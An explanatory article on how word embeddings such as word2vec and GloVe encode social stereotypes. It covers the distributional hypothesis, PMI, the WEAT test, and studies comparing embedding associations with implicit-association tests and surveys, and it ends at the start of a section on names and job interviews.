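# Do statistical models of word meaning encode social prejudice, and can cultural criticism read what they encode?

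## What are distributional semantics and cultural criticism?

Distributional semantics is a branch of linguistics and computer science that studies the meaning of words through statistics about where they occur. Researchers take a large collection of texts, called a corpus, record which words appear near which others, and give each word a list of numbers that summarises its surroundings. Words with similar surroundings get similar numbers. Search engines, translation programs and chatbots use versions of this idea.

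Cultural criticism is older than distributional semantics, and people mostly do it by hand. Critics interpret novels, advertisements, films and everyday talk to show the social assumptions and power relations in them. The two fields now share a subject because the numbers that distributional models use to represent words contain associations between social groups and attributes. "Association" is a neutral word for any such link. Many of these associations are stereotypes, which are widely shared and link a social group to a trait or role. The word "prejudice" adds a judgement that the association, or conduct based on it, is harmful or unjust.

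In a typical model of this kind, the English word "nurse" lies nearer to "she" than to "he". Social scientists measure this by drawing a line between the positions of "he" and "she" and looking at where each occupation falls along it (Arseniev-Koehler, 2021, *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*). The pattern also appears in analogies. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that in a model trained on news text, "father" is to "doctor" as "mother" is to "nurse" (reported in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

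A statistician would describe this as a fact about a corpus. "Nurse" and "she" appear in more similar contexts than "nurse" and "he", and someone else can recompute the size of the difference. That description doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps most of the nurses in the texts were women, or perhaps the writers used "she" for nurses whose sex they did not know.

A critic would read the sentences about nurses and ask who calls the nurse "she", in what kind of story, and who gives the orders in it. The critic would also ask whether a man in the job becomes a "male nurse", as though "nurse" alone did not cover him. From such passages a critic might argue that the texts treat care of the sick as women's work, done under a doctor's command. This kind of reading produces no measurement, and another critic may interpret the same passages differently.

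### The distributional hypothesis

The statistician's procedure depends on the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Textbooks usually credit it to two linguists, the American Zellig Harris (1909–1992) and the Englishman J. R. Firth (1890–1960).

Harris wrote in "Distributional Structure" (1954) that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". His example, which Benzon (2018) quotes in *Gavin 1.1*, compares "oculist", "eye doctor" and "lawyer". As a corpus grows, "oculist" and "eye doctor" turn up in almost the same environments. "Lawyer" does not, since people seldom write that the same lawyer has examined their eyes for twenty years. Harris added that the truth of such a sentence doesn't matter, only how often each word occurs in environments of that sort. A linguist can therefore compare two words by counting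 how often they occur in different environments, without first deciding what either word means.

Harris claimed only that use correlates with meaning, and whether use also constitutes meaning is still in dispute. He also knew of exceptions. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) cites his example of someone who "bumped into a pole", which could describe a minor accident or a chance meeting with an East European, even when the surrounding words are identical.

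The slogan of distributional semantics comes from Firth (1957), who wrote in a survey of his own theory in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" His example was "ass", which English speakers of his day regularly encountered in phrases like "You silly ass!" and "Don't be such an ass!" On this view, one of the meanings of "ass" is its habitual occurrence with words like "silly". Similarly, "cows" regularly occurs with "milk" and "milking", but "lionesses" does not. Firth called this habitual co-occurrence collocation.

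In the next paragraph, which is quoted less often, Firth warns against confusing collocation with context. By context he meant the much larger "context of situation", an idea he took from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski. It covers the people taking part, what they say and do, the relevant objects around them, and the effect of the words. Collocation was one layer of meaning among several. Firth discussed how language marks inferiority and superiority, class, religion, nationality and race under context of situation, several paragraphs before he reached collocation. He also did not care for counting, and on his first page he complains about people who pile up trivialities for statistical treatment.

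Brunila and LaViolette conclude that Harris and Firth held two different theories that share a name. Harris wanted a self-contained linguistics, free of "other features such as history or meaning", and he assumed that a community, or at least a single speaker, talks in one consistent dialect. The sociolinguist William Labov replied that in New York City even single speakers were too inconsistent for that assumption to hold. Firth would not separate words from the people who use them and the occasions when they do. Brunila and LaViolette judge that present-day researchers in distributional semantics follow Harris's approach, although they quote Firth.

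That judgement looks right, and it matters for the study of prejudice. An ordinary training corpus keeps the words but discards most of the circumstances in which they were written. The sentence "nurses are always women" adds the same counts whether the writer was a bigot, a satirist or a reporter quoting a complaint, and only the neighbouring sentences can reveal the difference. Researchers can recover some of this context by splitting a corpus by decade, region or online community, training a separate model on each part and comparing the results, a strategy that Brunila and LaViolette call comparative stratification. But this recovers the setting of a group of texts, while a critic usually wants to know the setting of a single remark.

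### Vectors, cosines and embeddings

The engineering has a separate origin in a memorandum on computer translation that Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote in July 1949. In *Translation*, Weaver (1949) asks the reader to imagine a book seen through an opaque mask with a hole one word wide. A reader who sees only "fast" cannot tell whether it means "rapid" or "motionless", but the ambiguity goes away if the hole is wide enough to show some number N of words on either side. Weaver considered the necessary size of N a question about the statistics of language, and he called for "statistical semantic studies" to answer it. Gavin, Jennings, Kersey and colleagues (2019), in *Debates in the Digital Humanities 2019*, trace the whole approach back to this proposal. Benzon observes, though, that Weaver's point of view differs from Harris's,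 since Weaver pictured one reader trying to work out a word in one text, while Harris had a whole corpus and only compared words' neighbours.

To compare neighbours by machine, one has to turn them into numbers. A vector, for this purpose, is just a list of numbers. Jurafsky and Martin build some by counting how often three context words occur near each of three target words in Wikipedia:

| | pie | data | computer |
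|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is the vector of the word at its left and gives that word a position, as two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room. A full table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often between 10,000 and 50,000. The arithmetic is the same as for three dimensions, though nobody can picture a space with that many.

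Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It runs from 1, for the same direction, through 0, for directions at right angles, to -1, for opposite directions. To compute it, one multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors, adds up the products, and divides the total by the lengths of both vectors:

cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Common words have large counts, so without the division they would look similar to nearly every other word. In the table above, "digital" and "information" have a cosine of 0.996, while "cherry" and "information" have one of 0.018. "Nurse" is nearer to "she" than to "he" if its cosine with "she" is larger.

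A vector that represents a word in this way is called a word embedding. The earliest embeddings were tables of counts like this one, which information retrieval researchers were using by the 1960s. Around 1990, a method called latent semantic analysis compressed such tables to about 300 numbers per entry. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, a program that learns short vectors by repeatedly guessing which words occur near each other. GloVe, from 2014, uses co-occurrence totals for the entire corpus. Both produce a single vector for each word, so "depression" has the same vector whether it describes a patient or an economy.

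Language models, which are systems trained to predict text, removed that restriction by giving a word a different vector in each context, so the two senses of "depression" no longer share one. The older idea is still taught, and the August 2026 release of *Speech and Language Processing* includes a chapter on embeddings in its volume on large language models.

Harris and Firth had little direct part in this later work. According to Brunila and LaViolette, most papers on vector models in the 1990s cited neither of them, and citations to them multiplied only after word2vec. To some extent, then, the field adopted Harris and Firth as its theorists after its models already worked. Nobody designed embeddings to test a theory of meaning, and their good performance does not settle which theory is correct.

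### Structuralism and the critics

Both the statistical and the critical approach owe something to structuralism, the theory that signs get their meaning from their relations to other signs in a system. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure founded it, and his colleagues published his lectures in 1916, after his death, as the *Course in General Linguistics*. One of his examples is the French word "mouton", which covers both the animal and its meat. English has "mutton" for the meat, so "sheep" has a narrower meaning than "mouton", even when both words refer to the same animal. Arseniev-Koehler finds three premises in the theory: meaning is relational, a coherent system underlies people's inconsistent usage, and a scholar can study that system as if it were fixed at one moment. Word embeddings fit the relational premise closely, since a single vector is uninformative without the others.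 Structuralists also looked for binary oppositions, pairs such as good and evil in which each term depends on the other, and the line from "he" to "she" is a numerical version of such an opposition. Firth fits poorly into this tradition because he thought the split between a sign's form and its content was an unnecessary nuisance and wanted linguists to drop it.

In the humanities, structuralism spread well beyond the study of language. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss applied it to kinship, and literary critics applied it to stories, fashions and advertisements. A related idea guides the history of concepts, a field led by the German historian Reinhart Koselleck. Gavin and colleagues summarise one of its principles by saying that "freedom" means nothing by itself and gains meaning only against a counterconcept such as "slavery". Many later critics rejected the idea of a closed and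 stable system but kept looking for oppositions and for which side of each a culture ranks higher.

Cultural criticism is the interpretation of texts and other works to show the social assumptions and power relations they carry. Critics start with wording, and interpreting the wording of a particular passage in detail is called close reading. They also look at who gets to speak, what goes unsaid because everyone is supposed to know it already, what readers of the period expected from a genre, and how the people a work describes received it. Feminist, Marxist and postcolonial critics weigh these things differently, but they agree that a good reading explains details that a rival reading doesn't. They will also let one passage outweigh a thousand others because it was influential or because it shows an assumption becoming hard to maintain. Simply counting words gives every occurrence the same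 weight. This protects statisticians against picking convenient examples, a constant risk for critics, but it also gives a cliché the same weight as a sentence that refutes it.

### Three questions

The case of "nurse" leaves three questions open, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

The position of "nurse" might reflect a steady pattern in how people write, or it might be an accident of the method. Jurafsky and Martin point out that word2vec can give different results on the same data because it starts from random numbers, and that individual documents can strongly affect the results. They recommend training many models on resampled documents and averaging the results. Even a stable result may not match what people believe about nurses or who actually works as one.

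Someone who knows the word "nurse" knows that it names a person who looks after the sick. It is less clear whether knowing the word includes expecting a woman, or whether that expectation is a belief about the world that also shows up in sentences containing the word. The distinction is hard to draw if a word's meaning is just its distribution, the contexts in which it appears. If distribution only correlates with meaning, a model may have learned many associations that don't belong in a definition.

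In a thought experiment, Benzon replaces every letter in a corpus with the next one in the alphabet, so that "dog" becomes "eph", and rebuilds the vector space. The geometry is exactly the same, because the disguised words have the same distribution as the originals, but no one can read it at a glance. It takes a person who knows the language to see that one cluster concerns hospitals and another concerns women. Weaver makes the same point with a story about a wartime mathematician who tested a deciphering technique on a coded message of about a hundred words. He didn't know that the original was in Turkish, which he could not read. He recovered the message with only small errors, but reported the next day that the technique had apparently not worked.

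## How do social associations in text become positions in a vector space?

Like Weaver's mathematician, a program that builds word vectors works on marks without access to their meaning. It begins by counting which words appear within a few words of each word in the corpus.

The researcher chooses the width of the window, which affects which words end up close together. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment with "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter novels. When the window reached two words to each side, the words most similar to "Hogwarts" were the names of other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. When it reached five, they were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "half-blood". Narrow windows tend to group words that could replace each other in a sentence, while wide windows tend to group words from the same topic. The width may therefore determine whether "nurse" ends up beside "midwife"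 or beside "ward".

### Counting against chance

Raw tallies are a poor guide to association because common words turn up near everything. "The" probably occurs near "nurse" far more often than "she" does, and nobody would conclude much from it. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words meet with how often they would meet if writers scattered them independently:

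PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of windows that contain both words, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain w and c respectively. A PMI of 0 means the words appear together as often as they would by chance. Each unit above 0 doubles that frequency, and each unit below 0 halves it.

In an invented corpus of 10,000 text windows, "nurse" occurs in 100, "she" in 1,000 and "he" in 2,000. Since "nurse" occurs in one window in a hundred, we would expect it by chance in 10 of the "she" windows and 20 of the "he" windows.

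| | Windows with this word | Expected meetings with "nurse" | Actual meetings | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 1,000 | 10 | 30 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 |
| he | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | log₂ 0.5 = -1 |

In the raw counts, "she" occurs near "nurse" three times as often as "he" does. Correcting for how often each pronoun occurs overall raises the ratio to six, because "he" is twice as common as "she" in the text.

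Researchers usually replace every negative value with 0, which gives positive PMI (PPMI). One reason is that two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, add a psychological reason. People easily think of things that go with Canada, such as snow, but find it much harder to think of things that don't, such as desert, so shared positive associations probably matter more to how similar two words seem. In the invented corpus, "he" now scores 0 with "nurse", the same as a word unrelated to nursing. The table still shows that "she" occurs with "nurse" more often than chance would predict, but no longer shows that "he" does so less often.

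PMI also tends to inflate the scores of rare words, which Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) call its "Achilles' heel" in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*. Suppose that "lamplighter" occurs only once in the invented corpus, in a window with "nurse". The expected number of co-occurrences by chance is 0.01, so the ratio is 100 and the PMI is 6.64, more than four times the score for "she". A common remedy is to raise the counts of the neighbouring words to the power of 0.75 before computing their probabilities, which makes rare words slightly more probable and so lowers their PMI.

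### Words that never meet

Each cell of a PPMI table records first-order co-occurrence, meaning that two words appear near each other, as "wrote" and "book" do. Two words have second-order co-occurrence when they appear near the same other words, as "wrote" and "said" do, whether or not they appear together. The cosine between two rows of the table measures second-order co-occurrence because it compares the words' neighbours.

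Suppose that the names Emily and Robert also occur in the invented corpus, and that neither ever shares a window with "nurse". Their PPMI scores with three neighbours might look like this:

| | she | he | hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 1.58 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Emily | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Robert | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |

The cosine of "nurse" and "Emily" is 0.47, and the cosine of "nurse" and "Robert" is 0. Nobody in this corpus has written that an Emily is a nurse. The two words are similar only because both occur with "she". Real tables have thousands of columns, so a single pronoun seldom determines how similar two words are. But the same mechanism can link people to an attribute that no writer has ever connected with them.

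The method also learns ordinary meaning this way, such as the similarity between "oculist" and "eye doctor". The arithmetic is the same for synonyms and stereotypes, so a program can't learn one and skip the other without being told which is which.

### Squeezing the table into short vectors

The full table consists mostly of zeros, and word2vec and GloVe replace each of its rows with a few hundred numbers.

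Word2vec does so without ever building the table. Its best-known version keeps two vectors for each word, one for its role as the target in the middle of a window and one for its role as a neighbour, and starts both from random numbers. Then it goes through the corpus window by window. When it reaches "apricot" in a recipe that mentions apricot jam, it pairs "apricot" with the real neighbour "jam" and also with a few words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy" and "matrix". For each pair it multiplies the two vectors together, as in the top half of the cosine formula, and converts the product into a probability that the pair is genuine:

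P(genuine) = 1 / (1 + e^(-w · c))

It then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of "jam" and lower that of "Tolstoy" and "matrix". Training on a large corpus involves billions of these adjustments.

Levy and Goldberg worked out where the corrections lead. If the vectors are long enough to fit every pair perfectly, the best possible value for a target word w and a neighbour c is

w · c = PMI(w, c) - log k

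where k is the number of random words for each real neighbour. A procedure that looks like a guessing game therefore ends up storing the same statistic that the table holds, shifted by a constant. With only a few hundred numbers per word the fit can't be perfect, and the training puts more weight on getting frequent pairs right than rare ones.

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, argue that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities reveal more than the probabilities themselves. In their corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was less than a tenth as likely. The ratios were close to 1 for "water" (1.36), which is related to both, and "fashion" (0.96), which is related to neither. The same calculation for "nurse" in the invented corpus gives a ratio of six, because the word occurs in 3% of the "she" windows and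 0.5% of the "he" windows.

Pennington and colleagues wanted differences between vectors to reproduce such ratios. If one subtracts the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and multiplies the result by the neighbour vector for "nurse", the answer should be close to the logarithm of six. This explains why the line from "he" to "she" carries information about occupations, although no one put it there. In the finished model, each word also has an adjustable constant b, and the program fits

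w · c + b_w + b_c = log(count of w with c)

with less weight on pairs whose count is below 100. Levy and colleagues point out that if the constants were equal to the logarithms of the words' frequencies, GloVe would be fitting something very close to PMI.

Shortening the vectors can affect the stereotypes they encode. In a full table, "car" and "automobile" are separate columns, so a word that occurs with "car" gains no similarity to a word that occurs with "automobile". Jurafsky and Martin suggest that short vectors may capture this similarity better. If so, "she", "her" and "woman" also stop being separate columns, and a word's weak links to each of them can add up to a stronger link to women. Jurafsky and Martin cite several studies in which gendered words were more gendered in the embedding than in the text.

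GloVe adds one more complication, because its designers represent each word by the sum of its target vector w and its neighbour vector c. Levy and colleagues multiply out the product for two words x and y:

(w_x + c_x) · (w_y + c_y) = w_x · w_y + c_x · c_y + w_x · c_y + c_x · w_y

The products w_x · w_y and c_x · c_y are large when x and y occur in similar contexts (second-order co-occurrence). The mixed products, w_x · c_y and c_x · w_y, are large when x and y occur near each other (first-order co-occurrence). A researcher who finds "nurse" close to "she" in GloVe therefore can't tell from the cosine alone whether writers used the two words near each other or only in similar contexts.

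### The Word Embedding Association Test

A single cosine is noisy because most words have several meanings. The standard solution adapts a psychological test from 1998, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words into paired categories by pressing keys as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists infer that they associate flowers with pleasantness. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) replaced reaction times with cosines to create the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They took their word lists from the earlier psychological studies to avoid choosing convenient ones, and found every association they looked for.

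The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, of equal size, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. X might contain "nurse" and "librarian", Y "engineer" and "carpenter", A words for women and B words for men. The association score of a target word w is its average cosine with A minus its average cosine with B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A - mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size is the difference between the average scores of X and Y, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words together:

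d = (mean of s over X - mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y)

Suppose the scores are 0.30 for "nurse", 0.10 for "librarian", -0.20 for "engineer" and 0.00 for "carpenter". The first two words average 0.20 and the last two average -0.10, so the difference is 0.30. The population standard deviation of the four scores is 0.18, and the effect size is 1.66. The largest possible effect size is 2, which occurs when every word within a set has the same score and the two sets differ. Some researchers use the sample standard deviation instead, which would give an effect size of 1.44 in this example.

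If every score were divided by ten, "nurse" would score 0.03 and "engineer" -0.02, which are very slight leanings. The standard deviation would also shrink by a factor of ten, so the effect size would still be 1.66. The effect size measures how far apart the two sets are relative to the spread among the words, not how strongly any word leans. Two corpora with the same effect size could therefore differ tenfold in the size of the underlying association.

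To assess statistical significance, the test compares the real division of the target words into X and Y with every other way of dividing them into two equal sets. It scores each division by subtracting the sum of the scores in Y from the sum in X. Four words allow six divisions. The real one gives 0.60, and the others give 0.40, 0, 0, -0.40 and -0.60. If ties count, the real division always ties with itself, so the smallest possible p-value for four words is 1 in 6, or about 0.17, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' formula counts only divisions that exceed the real one, which would give a p-value of 0 here. This difference soon becomes negligible as the sets grow, because eight words in each set allow 12,870 divisions, and 25 allow about 126 trillion.

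This p-value also means something different than it would in a psychological experiment because, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues stress, the "subjects" are words. A small p-value means that the split between these particular nouns or names is unlikely to come from an arbitrary grouping of them. It doesn't measure how much the people who wrote the corpus differ from one another.

### Do the words meet, or only share neighbours?

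The original tests used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text, so their results mix first-order and second-order co-occurrence. Apsel and Jones (2025) separated the two in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models* by rerunning all ten WEATs with co-occurrence scores instead of cosines between trained vectors. They computed the scores from a much smaller sample of web text, which had 67.2 million tokens after they removed punctuation and very common words.

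For first-order co-occurrence they used PPMI, with a window of five words on each side. For second-order co-occurrence they listed the strongest neighbours of each word in a pair, found the ones that both words shared, and added up the shared neighbours' PMI scores. The rest of the WEAT formula stayed the same. These are the effect sizes they found:

| Target words | Attribute words | First-order | Second-order |
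|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.02 | 1.39 |
| Instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.37 | 1.31 |
| White, Black names (39 each) | pleasant, unpleasant | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| White, Black names (18 each) | pleasant, unpleasant | 0.82 | 0.54 (not significant) |
| The same 18 names each | shorter lists of pleasant, unpleasant | 0.63 | -0.18 (not significant) |
| Male, female names | career, family | 1.67 | 1.40 |
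| Maths, arts | male, female terms | 1.20 | 0.45 (not significant) |
| Science, arts | male, female terms | 1.33 | 0.25 (not significant) |
| Mental, physical illness | temporary, permanent | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.71 |
| Young, old people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 0.88 | 0.56 (not significant) |

Nine of the ten associations were significant in first-order statistics and five in second-order statistics, and every one was significant in at least one of the two. Most of these stereotypes can therefore be explained by the words for the group and the words for the attribute appearing near each other more often than chance predicts, which a program can detect just by counting. The two sets of results are closer than the counts of nine and five make them seem. The average effect sizes were 1.02 for first-order and 0.83 for second-order statistics, and one of the second-order name tests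 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059).

Apsel and Jones found more surprising results when they broke the effect sizes into their components. A WEAT score is a difference between differences, so different patterns can produce the same number. In the first-order statistics for the gender and career test, men's names were associated equally with career and family. The whole effect came from women's names, which had weaker links than men's to career words like "salary" and "office", and stronger links to family words like "wedding" and "children". In the second-order statistics, men's and women's names no longer differed in their links to career words, and only the closer tie between women's names and family remained.

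In the largest test of names, both White and Black names appeared more with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones. The first-order effect size of 0.92 means that this gap was smaller for Black names, not that they appeared more with unpleasant words. White names also had higher scores than Black names with both kinds of word. Rarity may account for part of these differences. In a corpus of this size, an uncommon name will never appear with most of the fifty attribute words, and each missing pair scores 0, which lowers both of the name's averages and narrows the gap between them. If many of the Black names on the list are rare in the corpus, some of the effect could come from how seldom people write about people with those names rather than from what they write.

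The second-order statistics for the same names look worse, with White names about equally close to pleasant and unpleasant words and Black names closer to the unpleasant ones. Names typical of old people showed a similar reversal. They leaned slightly, but not significantly, towards pleasant words in direct co-occurrence and clearly towards unpleasant ones in indirect co-occurrence. Apsel and Jones suggest that people may praise directly and disparage indirectly, especially when they write about marginalised groups. That would interest a critic, who is used to looking for unstated contempt. But it is a conjecture, and the study contains no reading of the passages that produced the scores.

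Only the illness test failed in first-order statistics. Words for mental and physical illness both appeared near "permanent" words more than "temporary" ones. In second-order statistics, words for mental illness were closer to "temporary". Apsel and Jones think that writers may avoid calling mental illness unstable outright. This result also calls for caution, because each target set has only six words. The twelve words can be divided into two equal sets in 924 ways, so if ties count, the p-value can't be lower than 1/924, or about 0.0011. Apsel and Jones report a p-value below 0.001, so they presumably used the stricter formula, which excludes ties.

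In the tests on school subjects, arts words had stronger links than maths words to female terms and even to male ones. Maths words leaned slightly towards male terms and arts words slightly towards female terms. Neither difference was significant alone, and only the two combined produced the effect size of 1.20.

Apsel and Jones add that web text may not be typical and that the balance between direct and indirect co-occurrence could differ in news, books or speech to children. Their study shows that text contains enough information to produce the associations, but it does not show that an embedding acquires them from any particular text.

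### Removing the documents

The direct way to measure a document's contribution to an association is to delete the document, retrain the embedding and see whether the association changes. Doing this for every document is impractical when there are more than a million. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to estimate the contribution in GloVe, defined as the effect size with the document in the corpus minus the effect size without it. GloVe is trained on a table of co-occurrence counts, which is the sum of the tables for the separate documents. The method therefore subtracts one document's counts and estimates how the vectors of the test words would change, assuming that the neighbour vectors and the constants stay fixed. Only test words that occur near other words in that document need a new estimate.

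They tried this on about 29,000 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia and about 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. One of their two tests measured the association of science with men and arts with women, which had an effect size of 1.14 in the newspaper. They checked the estimates by removing documents and retraining. They had to remove documents in groups because GloVe gives slightly different results each time it runs, and this variation hides the effect of any single article. The squared correlation between the estimated and actual changes was at least 0.985 in every set-up.

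Brunet and colleagues also removed groups of documents at random. Only 2 of the 36 random removals changed an effect size significantly, compared with 38 of the 40 targeted removals, so the change depends on which documents are removed and not just on the corpus getting smaller. Removing documents selected with GloVe also weakened the association in word2vec. When they trained word2vec on the newspaper without the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the association in GloVe, word2vec's effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11. Those articles made up less than 1% of the corpus, and the embedding solved analogies as well as before.

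This is good causal evidence that the measured association comes from identifiable texts, but weaker evidence about how the association is spread through the newspaper. In GloVe, removing 0.07% of the articles, about a thousand, was enough to reverse the effect. This doesn't show that those articles were responsible for the *Times*'s picture of science as male, because the reversal came partly from changes to the vectors of a few rare words. Brunet and colleagues explain that many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. A rare word has few contexts, so a handful of articles can move its vector a long way, and the effect size gives it as much weight as a common word.

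Brunet and colleagues then read the 50 most influential articles. Some contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms of them alongside words for men or women. These articles changed the measured association through second-order co-occurrence, so a search for sentences where the test words appear together would have missed them. Most of the articles that strengthened the association were about the work of male scientists and engineers. The one that strengthened it most was an obituary of the astronomer Kaj Aage Strand, and another was a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men.

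None of these needs to contain a prejudiced sentence. An accurate and fair obituary of a male astronomer still adds to the count. The article with the second-largest effect in weakening the association was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", a report on unequal pay and recognition. It describes discrimination against women in science, but the embedding reflects only that women and astronomy appear in the same sentences. Several other articles that weakened the association have titles about estrogen and hormone therapy. Judging by those titles, women probably appear near scientific words as patients and research subjects, which lowers the score as much as if they had run the studies.

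## Do the associations match human attitudes and social facts?

Brunet and colleagues could identify which newspaper articles led an embedding to associate science with men, but not what the association reflects. It might reflect the writers' attitudes towards women, or it might reflect who worked in observatories at the time, regardless of those attitudes. The articles might also help to form attitudes, if people learn the association by reading such articles for years. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have compared embeddings with psychological tests, surveys and census tables. Most of the well-known comparisons date from 2017 to 2022. Apsel and Jones repeated one set of them in 2025 using plain co-occurrence scores and still found most of the associations.

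### Attitudes

The best-known comparison is with the IAT. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the version of the WEAT paper that appeared in *Science*, applied the word lists from eight published IATs to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. In a supplement they repeated the tests with word2vec vectors from about 100 billion tokens of Google News. These are the effect sizes:

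| Association | People tested | IAT | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| White names pleasant, Black names unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Men's names career, women's names family | 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths male, arts female | 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
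| Science male, arts female | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's unpleasant | 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 | -0.08 |

In GloVe, all eight associations have the same direction as in people, and all are statistically significant. Their sizes agree much less. The link between gender and career is the weakest of the eight in people and the strongest in GloVe, and the correlation between the sizes in people and in GloVe is about -0.14.

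Caliskan and colleagues warn that effect sizes from the IAT and the WEAT are not directly comparable, because the first depends on how much people's reaction times vary and the second on how much words' scores vary. With a WEAT effect size of 1.81, the difference between men's and women's names accounts for more than 80% of the variance in the scores of the sixteen first names. John, Paul and Mike score alike because they occur in much the same contexts. The effect size doesn't depend on how many writers share the association, and Caliskan and colleagues add that these writers do not represent any one population.

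Rare names are also a problem. Of the 50 Black names in the original IAT, 18 were too infrequent even in 840 billion tokens, so Caliskan and colleagues left them out, along with 18 White names chosen at random. In the news corpus, the effect for Black and White names fell to 0.58 and the effect for young and old people's names disappeared. Caliskan and colleagues attribute both results to that corpus's smaller size and noisier statistics for names. In the preprint, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had reported large and significant effects with word2vec in every experiment, so the published table is the one to use.

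Another problem is that Caliskan and colleagues only tested for associations that psychologists had already found in people, so their results can't show whether text also contains many associations that people don't have. Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, ran a much broader search. In seven ready-made embeddings, Rozado drew lines between pairs of groups and checked where 3,623 words with positive or negative labels fell along them. Most of the embeddings put negative words nearer to Black names, as Caliskan and colleagues had found. But the results for general words such as "Whites" and "Asians" were mixed, and positive words fell nearer the feminine end of most gender lines. Negative words fell nearer the ends representing old, plain-looking, working-class, Muslim and conservative people.

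Rozado also looked at 28 earlier papers on bias in embeddings, 26 of which dealt with gender. None of them considered that an association might be unfavourable to men. Women's more positive associations don't contradict the result on careers. The IAT's list of pleasant words includes "family", so a group can score well on pleasantness because writers associate it with home, even if it lies far from "salary".

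Rozado did not test whether people share these associations. Two other studies come closer to testing this. According to Bhatia (2017), in *The semantic representation of prejudice and stereotypes*, Lynott and colleagues showed in 2012 that people have the strongest biases on the IATs whose words co-occur most systematically on the web. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a comparison by Kurdi and colleagues of 20 social groups, such as Christians, Muslims and the unemployed. A well-known theory of stereotypes implies that groups seen as warm are no more likely, or even less likely, to be seen as competent. Kurdi and colleagues found that they were more likely to be, both in IAT results and in a word embedding trained on 600 billion tokens of online text. Because the theory did not predict this pattern, the agreement between the embedding and the IAT is better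 evidence of a match than agreement on an expected stereotype would be.

Surveys let researchers compare single words, and they cover associations that people are willing to state. For *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) asked 398 Americans to rate 59 words for class, gender and race. Respondents placed steak, for example, on a scale from 0, "very working class", to 100, "very upper class". In each embedding, the researchers subtracted "poor" from "rich", "poverty" from "affluence" and so on, averaged the differences to get a line from poverty to wealth, and took the cosine between each word's vector and that line. They made lines for gender and race in the same way. The cosines correlated with the survey ratings at 0.76 to 0.90 for gender and 0.53 to 0.58 for class, depending on the embedding.

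For race, the correlation between the embeddings and the survey ranged from 0.27 to 0.75. The lowest figure came from Google Books, where Kozlowski and colleagues had lowercased all the text, so the line from "black" to "white" probably captured colours as well as people. In the news embedding, which matched the survey best, opera came out as white and upper-class, jazz as Black and upper-class, and hip hop as Black and working-class, much as in the survey.

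Old surveys allow the same check for the past. In 1958, psychologists published ratings of 360 common words by 30 college students on 20 scales, such as kind to cruel and rounded to angular. Kozlowski and colleagues compared the ratings of 349 of these words with an embedding of books from the 1950s and found a positive correlation on every scale, above 0.60 on six of them. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) made a similar comparison in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, using 230 adjectives that people had rated as masculine or feminine in 1977 and again in 1990. The 1977 ratings correlated with embeddings from the 1970s, and the 1990 ratings with embeddings from the 1990s.

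No such survey exists for earlier decades. In the embedding for 1910, the adjectives most closely associated with women include "charming", "placid" and "delicate", while in the one for 1990 they include "maternal", "caring" and "emotional". It is reasonable to think Americans' ideas of women changed along those lines, but the embedding is the only measurement for 1910.

### Names and job interviews

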